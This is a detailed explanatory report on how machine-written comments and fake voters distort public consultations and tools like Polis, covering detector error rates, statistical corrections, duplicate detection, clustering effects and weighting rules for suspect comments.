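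Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts, which most earlier tests had left alone. When they added invisible characters, which change a detector's input but not what a reader sees, one simple detector flagged 98% of the human texts as machine-written. Removing the characters brought the rate back to 1%. An operator should therefore remove such characters before running any detector, since doing so does not disadvantage genuine contributors.

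Short comments are harder to classify. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the share of machine-written texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's share rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts at that length as machine-written. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer and 18% of those between 11 and 50 words. A ten-word objection contains so little evidence that an operator should usually not run the detector on it, and should report how many comments were too short to test.

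Results for languages other than English vary widely between tests. Dolezal and colleagues report perfect accuracy for Pangram 3 on texts longer than 50 words in English, French, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish. But *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer Pangram 4 caught 71% of machine-written text in a collection covering eight languages other than English. A free version of Pangram caught 36% of the same text, and Binoculars caught 15%. The two tests used different texts and mostly different languages, so neither figure is a reliable guide to accuracy in, for example, a consultation in Welsh.

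Translation can also make human writing look artificial. In one of Shill and Nandi's tests, software translated human texts into another language and back, and RADAR then flagged 37% of them as machine-written. A comment drafted in Polish and submitted in English has been translated only once, so the figure may not apply to it, but the result is still a good reason to test translated comments separately.

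In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, cited by Shill and Nandi, detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native writers. This is the best-known evidence on non-native writers, but it predates the current commercial detectors, so it shows a risk to check for and is weak evidence of their present error rates. Differences between other groups can be small. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an open detector built for GPT-2. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the rest.

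A detector's false positive rate can be much higher on a real collection than on standard test texts. Visokay and colleagues set the free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost none of the text was machine-written. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Consultation responses can contain similar boilerplate, such as repeated questions or a campaign's standard opening, which an operator can remove before running the detector.

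### Why most flagged comments can be human

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when machine-written text is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 comments are machine-written, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 160 of the 200 machine-written comments, but also 490 of the 9,800 human ones. Only 160 of the 650 flagged comments, or about 25%, are machine-written.

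Lowering the detector's false positive rate to 0.5% would cut the number of human comments it flags from 490 to 49, and about 77% of its flags would be right. One way to lower the rate is to flag a comment only when two different detectors agree. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the free version of Pangram and Binoculars made almost unrelated mistakes on human text. Only 5,278 of about 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, or 0.3%, were flagged by both, compared with 58% of the machine-written texts in a standard test collection. If both rates carried over to the 10,000 comments, about 80% of the flags would be right, but the pair would miss 84 of the 200 machine-written comments.

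In the invented consultation, machine-written text is common, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags. The detector that catches 80% of generated comments and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones would flag 800 of the 1,000 generated comments and 50 of the 1,000 genuine ones, so 94% of its flags would be right. An operator might reasonably think it safe to delete every flagged comment.

The deletion would remove 30 genuine supporters and 20 genuine opponents along with the 800 generated comments, leaving 570 comments for the proposal and 580 against, 200 of them generated. The report would then put opposition at 50.4% (580 of 1,150). That is better than the 70% in the raw data, but it is still a false majority, about ten points above the true 40%.

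Most of the remaining error comes from generated comments that the detector misses. To bring reported opposition down to 41%, the detector would need a true positive rate of about 98.4% at the same false positive rate. The two-detector rule would do worse than the single detector here, because it would miss 42% of generated comments and leave reported opposition at about 58%, even though nearly all of its flags would be right. An operator who judges detectors only by the share of their flags that are right could easily choose the worse one.

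Commercial detectors can reach the required rate on plain machine-written text. With a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, deleting the flagged comments would leave opposition at 40.6%. But an attacker who imitates real commenters or keeps every comment very short may lower the true positive rate without the operator noticing. If it falls to 50%, deleting the flagged comments would leave opposition at 60%.

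### Correcting the total

An operator who knows a detector's error rates can correct the totals without deciding who wrote each comment. The flagged share of a dataset is made up of machine-written comments that the detector caught and human ones that it flagged wrongly:

flagged share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Here the true share is the proportion of comments that are machine-written. Rearranging gives:

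true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the first example, the detector flagged 6.5% of 10,000 comments, and (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives the correct 2%.

In the invented consultation, the operator should apply the formula to each side separately, because all the generated comments are on one side. Of the 600 comments for the proposal, the detector flags 30, or 5%. This equals its false positive rate, so the estimated number of generated comments is zero. Of the 1,400 comments against, it flags 820 (800 generated and 20 genuine), or 58.6%. The formula then gives a machine-written share of 71.4%, or 1,000 comments, which leaves 400 genuine ones. Estimated opposition is therefore 400 of 1,000 genuine comments, which matches the true figure of 40%.

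This calculation excludes no genuine contributors, because the operator deletes nothing. But it corrects only the count. The operator still does not know which 400 of the 1,400 opposing comments are genuine, so a model that summarises all 1,400 will overstate the reasons given in the generated comments.

The correction also depends on accurate error rates. Suppose genuine opponents use AI help more than supporters do, perhaps because a campaign group offers them a writing tool. Their comments are genuine, so flagging them counts as a false positive here even if a model wrote most of the words. If the false positive rate for genuine opponents is 15%, the detector flags 60 of their comments as well as the 800 generated ones. An operator who still assumes a 5% rate would estimate that 1,053 of the 1,400 comments against are generated and only 347 are genuine, and would report 36.6% opposition.

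Overestimating the detector's true positive rate favours the attacker. If the generated comments imitate real people so well that the detector catches only half of them, it flags 520 of the 1,400 opposing comments. An operator who assumes a rate of 80% would estimate that 600 are generated, attribute the other 800 to genuine opponents, and report 57% opposition.

The formula is also unstable when the two rates are close. For RADAR on 50-word texts, Shill and Nandi measured rates of 74% and 61%. Dividing by that 13-point difference would turn a one-point error in the flagged share into an error of almost eight points in the result.

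Operators therefore need to measure both rates on text like their own. Old responses to the same organisation's consultations are a good source of human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays submitted before ChatGPT's release in this way. It found very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only "AI" labels counted as AI use, but much higher rates when "mixed" labels counted too. For GPTZero, counting mixed labels and accepting less confident results raised the rate about tenfold.

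The operator cannot use old responses to measure how often a detector flags people who now use AI to help them write. That requires current comments from people confirmed to have taken part, for instance by contacting a random sample of senders. If the operator confirms 200 opponents and the detector flags 30 of their comments, the rate is 15% and the corrected estimate returns to 40%. With a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%, which would put the estimate between about 38% and 42%.

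To measure the true positive rate, the operator can have several current models write comments of the right length and language, then run the detector on them. The detector's developers should not have used these texts for training. Visokay and colleagues found that including such texts would have raised their estimate of the free Pangram version's true positive rate from 73% to 90% and lowered their estimate of AI text on the web by about a fifth. Even a careful test covers only the kinds of generated comments the tester thought of, so it makes sense to publish the estimate under several assumed true positive rates.

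### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate how much of a corpus is machine-written without labelling individual texts. Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 1% of human comments and 6% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a new set of comments, a simple estimate of the machine-written share is (3 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 40%. This is the same formula as before, with the word as a very weak detector. An estimate from one word could be wrong for many reasons, so the full method uses many words.

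Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed the method to study reviews that scientists write of papers submitted to AI conferences. They treated the reviews as a mixture of two sources. P is the probability distribution of human-written reviews, Q is that of AI-generated ones, and α is the share that comes from Q:

(1 − α)P + αQ

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of document x under the two distributions. The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, found by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all documents. The researchers used only adjectives in their main experiments because these gave more stable results than other parts of speech.

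*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with old human reviews and a matching set written by a model given the same instructions as the human reviewers. Researchers estimate P from the human reviews and Q from the model's, then test the method on mixtures whose machine-written share they know before applying it to new reviews. A consultation operator could estimate P from responses written before ChatGPT and Q from several models' answers to the current consultation question.

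The method suits a large consultation better than a small one, because word frequencies in a few dozen comments vary a lot by chance. Nobody is accused of using AI, but the operator cannot use the estimate to decide which comments to investigate. The method's main weakness is that P and Q can go out of date. Comments in an old consultation about bus fares may contain different adjectives from those in a new one about wind farms, and people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary. A template letter written by a person could also shift the estimate if it contains an unusual adjective.

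The operator should estimate each side separately, because a single figure for the whole dataset does not show which side's total the machine-written comments have inflated. The estimate also includes comments by real people who used AI help, and word frequencies cannot separate these from comments by fabricated people. An estimate of 20% among supporters and 60% among opponents would be a good reason to look more closely at the opponents' submission records, but it would not justify subtracting 60% of the opponents.

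### How much AI text there is online

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and allowed for detector errors that differed between languages and types of website. Their estimates were 33% for English-only pages, 30% for .com addresses and 6% for .gov addresses. Pangram gave the researchers free access to its commercial detector, but they say the company did not direct their decisions.

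Other estimates differ a lot. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) also used Common Crawl and a free version of Pangram to study 490,000 English pages. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), about 10% of pages in the July 2026 sample showed strong signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues estimated that about 35% of newly published pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

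Much of the difference comes from what each study measured. Figures for the whole web include old pages, mostly written by people, so they are lower than figures for new pages. Page age does not explain why Pew found 10% and Visokay and colleagues found 33% for English pages in the same archive. Pew did not correct for AI text that its detector missed, but correcting for a true positive rate of 73% would only raise its figure to about 14%. Pew's stricter definition of AI authorship probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Operators therefore have reason to be wary of any prevalence figure given without a definition and a threshold.

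None of these studies measures individual comments. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, about 80 English words, and treated a whole comment thread as one document. They say their results do not cover social platforms.

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT with a strict threshold on 9 million Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024, across 51 communities. The monthly share of flagged comments peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers and never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics, which is closer to the discussions a government might want to summarise. These figures are now old, and they leave out about three-quarters of the original comments, mostly because the researchers tested only those with at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words).

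The r/politics figure could also consist largely of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human comments and caught 70% of machine-written ones, a flagged share of 1.28% would mean that only about 0.4% of comments were machine-written. La Cava and colleagues describe their estimate as very conservative because of the strict threshold, which should have kept false alarms low. But they do not correct for any that remained, and even a small false-alarm rate can account for much of a flagged share this close to zero.

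*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written comments did not increase faster in communities where people ask for information than in others. Machine-written comments could still have increased in all of the communities, because this result only compares rates of increase. One of the paper's two detectors could reliably recognise comments only from GPT-4o, and the other only from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so both could miss comments from many other models that people might use.

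These studies give an operator a rough expectation at best. Machine-written text is common enough online that finding some in a consultation is unsurprising, but no published figure for the web can replace measuring the consultation's own comments.

### Machine-written comments from real people

US government agencies have received large numbers of AI-written responses, many of them from real senders. An agency that wants to buy something may publicly ask companies for information or proposals. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said that such requests used to attract perhaps 10 responses and now attract 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us". FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* reports that software companies now sell tools for drafting these responses.

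A perfect detector might flag most of the 500 responses, but that would not show that the companies were invented or did not want the contract. The agencies need to find out whether a company can do the work. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked vendors how it could distinguish "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from purely AI-generated responses. The Defense Department has said it may use AI to help analyse proposals, with officials making the final decisions.

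The same reasoning applies to public comments, where an AI-assisted comment still counts as one person's view. A detector cannot distinguish a real resident who used AI from an invented one, because it uses only the wording, which doesn't show whether the named sender exists or agrees with the comment.

Detectors also differ in how often they flag text that a person and a model wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested them on 258 such texts, in which the model had typically written about three-quarters of the words. The free version of Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. Pangram's models also flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. So an operator who deletes flagged comments may exclude people for accepting a few suggested sentences, and the number excluded will depend heavily on which detector the operator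 uses.

In the invented consultation, if the false positive rate is 15% for opponents and 5% for supporters, deletion removes 60 genuine opponents and 30 genuine supporters. Reported opposition falls to 48.6%, which is closer to the true 40% than the 50.4% in the earlier example, but only because deletion removes 40 more genuine opponents. An auditor who looked only at the final percentage would conclude that the detector had improved.

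A wrong flag can also harm someone's reputation. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the prize had not announced a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. Someone whose comment is dropped from a consultation may never find out and so have no chance to object.

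An operator can avoid much of this harm by keeping detector scores out of decisions about individual comments. The operator can instead use the scores to choose which batches to check more closely, looking at arrival times, addresses and named senders. If those checks find nothing wrong, a flagged comment should count like any other.

The form can also ask whether the respondent used AI and whether the final text expresses their view. A false commenter can lie, so the answers cannot show that a suspicious batch is genuine. But if the organisers promise that using AI will not affect how they count a comment, honest respondents have less reason to hide it. Their answers would show whether one side uses AI help more, the difference that produced the 36.6% error.

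## Grouping and counting comments when many are generated

An operator who cannot tell who wrote each comment can still look for comments that share a source. This is worth doing before the pipeline counts anything, because the number of comments on a topic often determines whether the summary includes it.

### Finding copies and rewrites

Campaigns sent copied comments long before language models existed, so researchers who study public comments routinely look for near-duplicate families, sets of comments so alike that they probably share a source. Of the 1,260 comments in *When Models Disagree* (2026), 475 were near-duplicates of nine campaign templates. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) examined 6,513 comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that about a third belonged to such families, the largest of which had 608 members.

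The simplest test looks for identical openings. *When Models Disagree* ignored capitals, punctuation and extra spaces, then grouped comments whose first 500 characters matched. This works well on a form letter with a personal note at the end, but it fails if the sender rewrites the first sentence.

Comparing short word sequences is more robust. "The new charge will hurt small shops on the high street" contains nine three-word sequences. If somebody changes "hurt" to "damage", three change and six stay the same. The two versions together contain 12 distinct sequences, so their Jaccard similarity (shared sequences divided by all distinct ones) is 6 / 12, or 0.5. The same change in a 200-word letter would leave the similarity at 0.97, so a threshold that suits long letters can miss obvious copies among short comments.

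Comparing every pair is slow in a large consultation, since 100,000 comments make about 5 billion pairs. MinHash, a common shortcut, puts all the word sequences in a random order and records which of a comment's sequences comes first. The chance that two comments have the same first sequence equals their Jaccard similarity. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes how to clean text for training language models, repeats this with 112 random orders and splits the results into 14 bands of eight. It compares two texts only if all eight results match in at least one band. For texts with similarity s, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 92% when s is 0.8 and 5% when s is 0.5.

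The last step links every pair above the threshold and treats all connected texts as one family. *DOCKET* used MinHash and analysed one comment from each family to reduce the influence of mass campaigns. But if comment A resembles B and B resembles C, linking puts all three in one family even if A and C have little in common.

Word matching misses paraphrases. "The fee would drive customers away from local retailers" makes nearly the same point as the sentence about small shops, but the two share no three-word sequence. An operator can find rewrites like this by comparing embeddings instead.

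*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on old US newspaper articles, many of them copies of the same agency stories. Editors had cut the copies and scanning had garbled them, so two copies had an average similarity of only 30% on three-word sequences. The researchers scored each method by how well its groups matched groups made by hand, with 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Word overlap scored 75.0 and MinHash 73.7, while an embedding model trained on examples of copied articles scored 91.5.

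An embedding model without that training scored 70, lower than plain word overlap. Most operators have no labelled examples of rewritten comments, so their scores would probably be closer to 70. The trained model learned to recognise articles that editors had shortened, which is a different task from recognising an argument that a language model has written from scratch 500 times.

### Why a looser threshold merges people who agree

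Two comments can have equally close embeddings whether one person rewrote the same comment or two people independently made the same point. In Silcock and colleagues' test, the trained model's false matches were typically different articles about the same story, articles containing the same quotation, or updated versions of earlier reports. The equivalent in a consultation would be a match between separate comments from two neighbours who both worry about parking.

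*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) used a strict measure of surface similarity, with a threshold of 0.90, to avoid merging comments that made the same point in different words. The researchers also checked all 47 near-duplicate pairs by hand. By contrast, *LSHBloom* (2024) got its best results on a different collection with a Jaccard threshold of 0.5, and found that the threshold affected accuracy more than the number of random permutations did. An operator should therefore choose the threshold by hand-checking a sample of the consultation's own comments, especially pairs that score just above and below it.

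Suppose that in the invented consultation, the 600 genuine supporters give ten reasons, each given by 60 people, and the 400 genuine opponents give eight, each given by 50. The 1,000 generated comments give two other reasons against the proposal, with 500 comments for each. The operator counts every family once, which is one of several possible ways to weight them.

With a strict threshold, the software might link 200 of the 500 comments behind each generated reason and no genuine ones. Each generated reason would count as 301 voices, and reported opposition would be 63%. A looser threshold might link 450 of each 500, but also 30 of the people behind each genuine reason. Reported opposition would fall to 47%, much closer to the true 40%. But the 1,000 genuine people would count as only 478 voices, and the two generated reasons, at 51 voices each, would still be the reasons against the proposal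 with the most voices.

Even a correct match between comments does not show that any of the commenters are fake. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* removed duplicates because they added no new information, which makes sense in a study of commenters' evidence. But in a summary that reports how many people object, keeping only one of 608 matching letters could leave 607 signers out of the count. It is better to show the operator each family of matching comments, with its size and submission records, before deciding how much it should count.

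### What a flood does to text clusters

Many topic-modelling programs use density-based clustering, which groups comments that have enough neighbours within a set distance and labels isolated ones as noise. If someone generates 500 comments from one prompt, the comments will probably have similar structure and vocabulary as well as the same argument, so their embeddings should lie close together. Genuine commenters who share a reason also add anecdotes and other complaints, which spreads out their comments' embeddings. The generated comments can therefore form a large, distinct topic while the algorithm labels some genuine ones as noise.

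An analyst may mistake that neatness for quality. Analysts often choose settings that produce compact, well-separated clusters, which here would favour settings that suit the generated comments. In related work cited by Silcock and colleagues, Schofield and colleagues (2017) found that heavy duplication can overwhelm the real topics in a collection.

A flood of generated comments can also push genuine topics below a percentage cut-off, as in the earlier example about wheelchair access. With a 3% cut-off, all 18 genuine reasons would qualify before the flood, but the eight opposing ones would not after it. A fixed minimum of 30 comments would avoid this problem.

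A language model that extracts topics from batches, as the UK government's Consult does, may be less likely to miss small topics. Adding the generated comments raises the chance that a random batch of 40 lacks a particular opposing reason from about 13% to 36%. But 2,000 comments make 50 batches, so the reason would still appear in most of them. The generated comments would reduce the reason's share of the final count much more than its chance of being found.

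There is some evidence that comments generated from the same prompt cluster tightly. Cirulli and colleagues compared real Reddit comments with GPT-4 replies to threads from two forums, one that supported Donald Trump in 2016 and one that supported Hillary Clinton. Replies that the model wrote from a single invented user history, either for or against the candidate, tended to resemble one another more than replies it wrote from the histories of different real users. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings distinguished real users from generated ones with an F1 score of about 0.99 in both forums.

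That score is for users, not single comments, because the researchers averaged the embeddings of everything each user wrote, about 52 comments per person in the Clinton forum. Averaging removes much of the random variation between comments, but most people submit only one comment to a consultation. In plots of individual comments, real and generated ones also appear separate, but the plotting method preserves which comments are neighbours better than it preserves the distances between groups. The experiment covered only two partisan forums, and the researchers call for tests elsewhere. An attacker who varied the prompts might also produce a looser cluster.

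If the separation holds in consultations, one subject could appear as two topics, with genuine comments about cost in one cluster and generated comments about cost in another. An operator who finds such a pair should check the submission records before merging them. A dense cluster could also come from real people who used the same campaign's writing tool.

In the invented consultation, the number of genuine reasons that survive depends heavily on the rule for including topics:

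| Topics in the report | Genuine comments only | With the generated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest overall | 5 supporting | 2 generated, 3 supporting |
| Five largest on each side | 5 supporting, 5 opposing | 5 supporting, 2 generated, 3 opposing |
| All with at least 5% of comments | 10 supporting, 8 opposing | 2 generated |

A report on the five largest topics would contain the two generated reasons, with 500 comments each, and three supporting reasons, with 60 each. It would omit every genuine opposing reason, because each has only 50 comments. A clean report of the same length would omit them too, but without the generated reasons to hide the omission, its readers could notice that it gave no reasons against a proposal that 40% of commenters opposed.

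If the generated comments repeated two of the opponents' own reasons, those two would have 550 comments each. The report would then include two real objections, with their support greatly exaggerated, and leave out the other six.

Ranking topics separately for each side protects some genuine reasons, but the attacker still takes two of the opponents' five places. Listing every topic that passes a fixed minimum size would keep all the genuine reasons but make the report longer, with 20 topics here and perhaps hundreds in a large consultation.

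### How Polis groups people by their votes

Polis clusters participants by their votes on statements, so rewording one argument a thousand times does not by itself create a large group. Participants see one statement of up to 140 characters at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass.

The software stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. If agree is 1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0, a participant's row might begin 1, −1, 0. Most of the matrix is usually empty because few people vote on everything. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Grossi writes that Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Grossi objects that this attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

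In a Polis conversation with 128 statements, each participant is a point in a 128-dimensional space. Polis reduces this to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the plane closest to the points by total squared distance. It then groups participants with k-means clustering, which places a set number of centres and assigns each participant to the nearest one, keeping the total squared distance to the centres as small as it can. Grossi points out that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their position.

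In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations containing about 6.9 million votes. About three-quarters of the conversations with a reported number of groups had two. The software considers between two and five groups, so a report of two is weak evidence of a real divide.

The reported groups also depend on the history of the conversation, because each update starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting ends, but does not claim that the new numbers are better.

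An auditor may want to know how suspected fake voters affected the grouping. If the auditor removes them, recalculates and finds three groups instead of the reported two, the recalculation alone may explain the difference. The auditor should first recalculate with everyone included, then without the suspected fake voters, and compare those two results.

### What fake voters and fake statements can change

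Gelauff did not test an attack, but the method gives some indication of what an attack could do. In its basic form, Polis identifies participants by a browser cookie, so one person can clear the cookie and return as a new participant. An account usually needs at least seven votes before the software includes it in the groups, and a program can easily cast that many.

Fake voters who copy a real group's votes make that group look larger, just as generated comments inflate one side's total. They also change a statement's average vote, which Polis uses to fill in missing votes. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, a statement with 30 people agreeing and 10 disagreeing has an average of 0.5. Adding 60 fake disagreements lowers it to −0.4, so Polis treats someone who never saw the statement as leaning against it.

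Fake voters with unusual opinions can hide a real disagreement. Suppose supporters and opponents disagree on two of ten statements and vote the same way on the other eight. If votes are coded as +1 or −1, the squared distance between a supporter and an opponent is 2 × 2², or 8. Now suppose 1,000 fake voters side with the opponents on the two disputed statements but vote against everyone on six of the others. Their squared distance is 24 from an opponent and 32 from a supporter. The best division into two groups then puts the fake voters in one and all the genuine participants in the other. The groups would no longer separate supporters from opponents, which is the disagreement the consultation was meant to explore, although a division into three would recover it.

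A fake group could also prevent a statement from counting as group-informed consensus, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as likely approval both inside and outside any given group.

Votes also affect which statements Polis shows people next. Its usual formula favours statements that win agreement or separate the groups. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements, if both separate the groups equally well. A few early passes can also keep most later participants from seeing a statement. Fake voters who arrive early might therefore stop genuine people from ever voting on a statement. Votes did not affect priority in this way between March 2025 and July 2026, when a software bug gave statements equal priority.

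A fake statement has less effect by itself. Polis automatically records its author as agreeing with it, but the statement provides little information about how other participants differ until they vote on it. Its main harm is taking up participants' time. In Gelauff's data, conversations with 10% more statements received only about 2% more votes per participant. If that relationship held when an attacker doubled the number of statements, each participant would cast about 14% more votes and the average statement would receive 43% fewer.

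Organisers can approve statements before participants see them, as they did in 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy. This takes staff time and can delay genuine ideas until most participants have left. If organisers reject a statement later, Polis ignores its votes when forming groups, but participants have already spent time on it. Across the conversations, participants cast about 161,000 votes on statements that organisers later rejected, excluding authors' automatic votes. Polis does not tell authors whether their statements were rejected, so someone whose genuine statement is rejected as fake gets no explanation.

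The rule for choosing statements to publish can limit how much space a fake group takes. Suppose the 600 supporters, 400 opponents and 1,000 fake voters each approve only their own group's statements, and the report has room for five. Choosing by total approvals gives all five places to the fake voters. Grossi describes a proportional rule that gives each participant a score of 1 for the first chosen statement they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Choosing the set of five statements with the highest total score gives the fake voters three places and each genuine group one.

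Another rule in Grossi's paper counts only whether each participant approves at least one chosen statement. The fake voters gain nothing from a second chosen statement, so the rule protects small genuine groups from one large bloc. But an attacker could divide the fake voters into several small groups with different opinions.

### Manipulation by verified users

Checking identities would remove most fake voters, but verified people can still coordinate what they write. Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, simulated a poll in which 1,000 people had one vote each. Participants could also write a justification, endorse an existing one, or give none. Before voting, each person saw up to 20 justifications from each side, ranked by endorsements.

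Each justification had tags for the reasons it gave, chosen from a list of 30 for each side. The researchers measured coverage, the share of the reasons raised so far that appeared in the justifications a person saw. Without an attack, coverage averaged about 0.81.

The attackers voted honestly, but each wrote a justification with the same two tags and linked it to the most popular justifications on both sides. A link passed on some of the popular text's endorsements, so the near-identical justifications rose in the ranking and displaced more varied ones. When each link passed on full credit, coverage fell to 0.65 with attackers at 5% of participants and to 0.34 with attackers at 25%. At the lower figure, if all 30 reasons on each side had already come up, an average participant would see about 10 of them instead of 24.

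Giving less credit for links that few people had made helped, but coverage still fell to 0.46 at 25%. Coverage did not measurably change when attackers linked to a popular justification but gave an ordinary variety of reasons. It fell when they filled the list with the same two reasons, much as the generated comments fill places in a five-topic report.

These figures assume that attackers arrived evenly throughout the poll. Alssadi and colleagues warn, without giving figures, that attackers who arrive first could gain an early lead in endorsements that neither identity checks nor weaker links would prevent. Honest participants who vote early are also at a disadvantage, because they see only the few reasons others have raised by then.

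The researchers suggest a filter that merges a new justification, or leaves it out of recommendations, if the list already covers all its reasons. This would counter the attack directly, but it could also hide a genuine late justification that supports a familiar reason with better evidence. The simulation used template texts with known tags. In a real consultation, people or a language model would have to identify the reasons, and an attacker could try to make an old reason look new.

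## Giving suspect comments less weight

An operator who finds comments that probably share a source can reduce their weight, the amount each one adds to a total, instead of deleting them. A comment with a weight of 1 counts in full and one with a weight of 0 is removed, so 100 comments with a weight of 0.1 count as much as ten at full weight. The reported share of opposition is then the total weight of the opposing comments divided by the total weight of all comments.

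To compare the rules for setting weights, suppose that the 1,000 generated comments in the invented consultation fall into ten near-duplicate families of 100, and that the matching software finds all ten and links no genuine comments. Because this assumes perfect matching, the results show how well each rule could work at best.

### The weighting rules

The most direct rule sets the weight from the evidence about each comment:

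weight = probability that the comment is genuine

If the probabilities are accurate, the weights add up to the expected number of genuine comments. The earlier detector that catches 80% of generated comments flags 820 opposing comments, 20 of them genuine, and leaves 580 unflagged, 380 of them genuine. Each flagged opposing comment therefore gets a weight of 20/820, or about 0.02, and each unflagged one gets 380/580, or about 0.66. The weights of all the opposing comments add up to 400. The estimated number of generated comments among supporters is zero, so all 600 supporting comments keep a weight of 1, and reported opposition is 40%.

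Correcting the total without weights gives the same percentage, but weights also improve the account of people's reasons. Generated comments make up 71% of the opposing comments but only 38% of the opposing comments' total weight.

The operator has to estimate the probabilities separately for each side. Pooling the two sides gives every flagged comment a weight of about 0.06 and every unflagged one about 0.83, which puts reported opposition at 52.7%, a false majority. But separate probabilities are hard to defend in public, because a genuine opponent's comment gets a weight of only two-thirds even if it looks entirely normal, while a supporter's gets a weight of one.

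Other rules need no probabilities, only the size of each family. For a family of n comments:

- One voice per family: family total = 1, so each comment has a weight of 1/n.
- Square root: family total = √n, so each comment has a weight of 1/√n.
- Cap of c voices: family total = the smaller of n and c, so each comment in a family larger than c has a weight of c/n.

A comment that belongs to no family has n = 1 and counts in full under all of these rules. If each family counts as one comment, the generated comments count as ten, and reported opposition is 410 of 1,010, or 40.6%. Under the square-root rule, each family counts as ten comments, so the generated comments count as 100 and opposition is 500 of 1,100, or 45.5%. A cap of ten per family gives the same result here.

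Under the square-root rule, a family has to become four times as large to double its influence. The generated comments can still dominate the reasons. If cost is the complaint in all ten families, it gets 100 voices under this rule, twice as many as any of the eight genuine reasons against the proposal. It would get ten if each family had one voice.

An attacker can weaken any of these rules by producing many small families instead of a few large ones. If the 1,000 generated comments fall into k equal families, they count as √(1,000k) voices under the square-root rule, k voices under one voice per family, and up to 10k under a cap of ten. A false majority needs more than 200 voices, which takes 41 families under the square-root rule, 201 under one voice per family, and 21 under the cap. The number of families also depends on the matching software, because software that misses paraphrases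 splits one source into many families.

An operator can also cap the combined weight of comments from one account or network address. If the generated comments in the invented consultation came from five addresses, a cap of three comments per address would make them count as 15 comments and lower reported opposition to 40.9%. Like a limit on submissions, the cap has no effect if every comment comes from a different address.

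A cap on weight is gentler than a limit on submissions. If 40 people comment from the same library and the cap is three, each comment gets a weight of 0.075, so the 40 people together count as only three. All 40 comments stay in the dataset, and the summary can still include what they say.

### Form letters and organised campaigns

Real people also produce large families of similar comments. Suppose that 200 of the 400 genuine opponents sign one form letter. True opposition is still 40%, but the rules that use only family size now discount these people too:

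| Rule | Generated comments, no form letter | Generated comments and form letter | Form letter, no generated comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every comment | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Square root | 45.5% | 34.4% | 26.3% |
| Cap of ten per family | 45.5% | 34.1% | 25.9% |
| One voice per family | 40.6% | 26.0% | 25.1% |
| Delete every family | 40.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Counting each family as one voice, which looked almost perfect against the generated comments, now gives an error of 14 points. The square-root rule gives 34.4%, which seems better only because two errors partly cancel out. It counts the 200 signers as 14 voices, which lowers opposition, and the 1,000 generated comments as 100, which raises it. Without an attack, the square-root rule also gives about 26%.

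A reasonable argument for discounting signatures is that signing a letter takes less effort than writing one, so a signature may be weaker evidence of how much a person cares.

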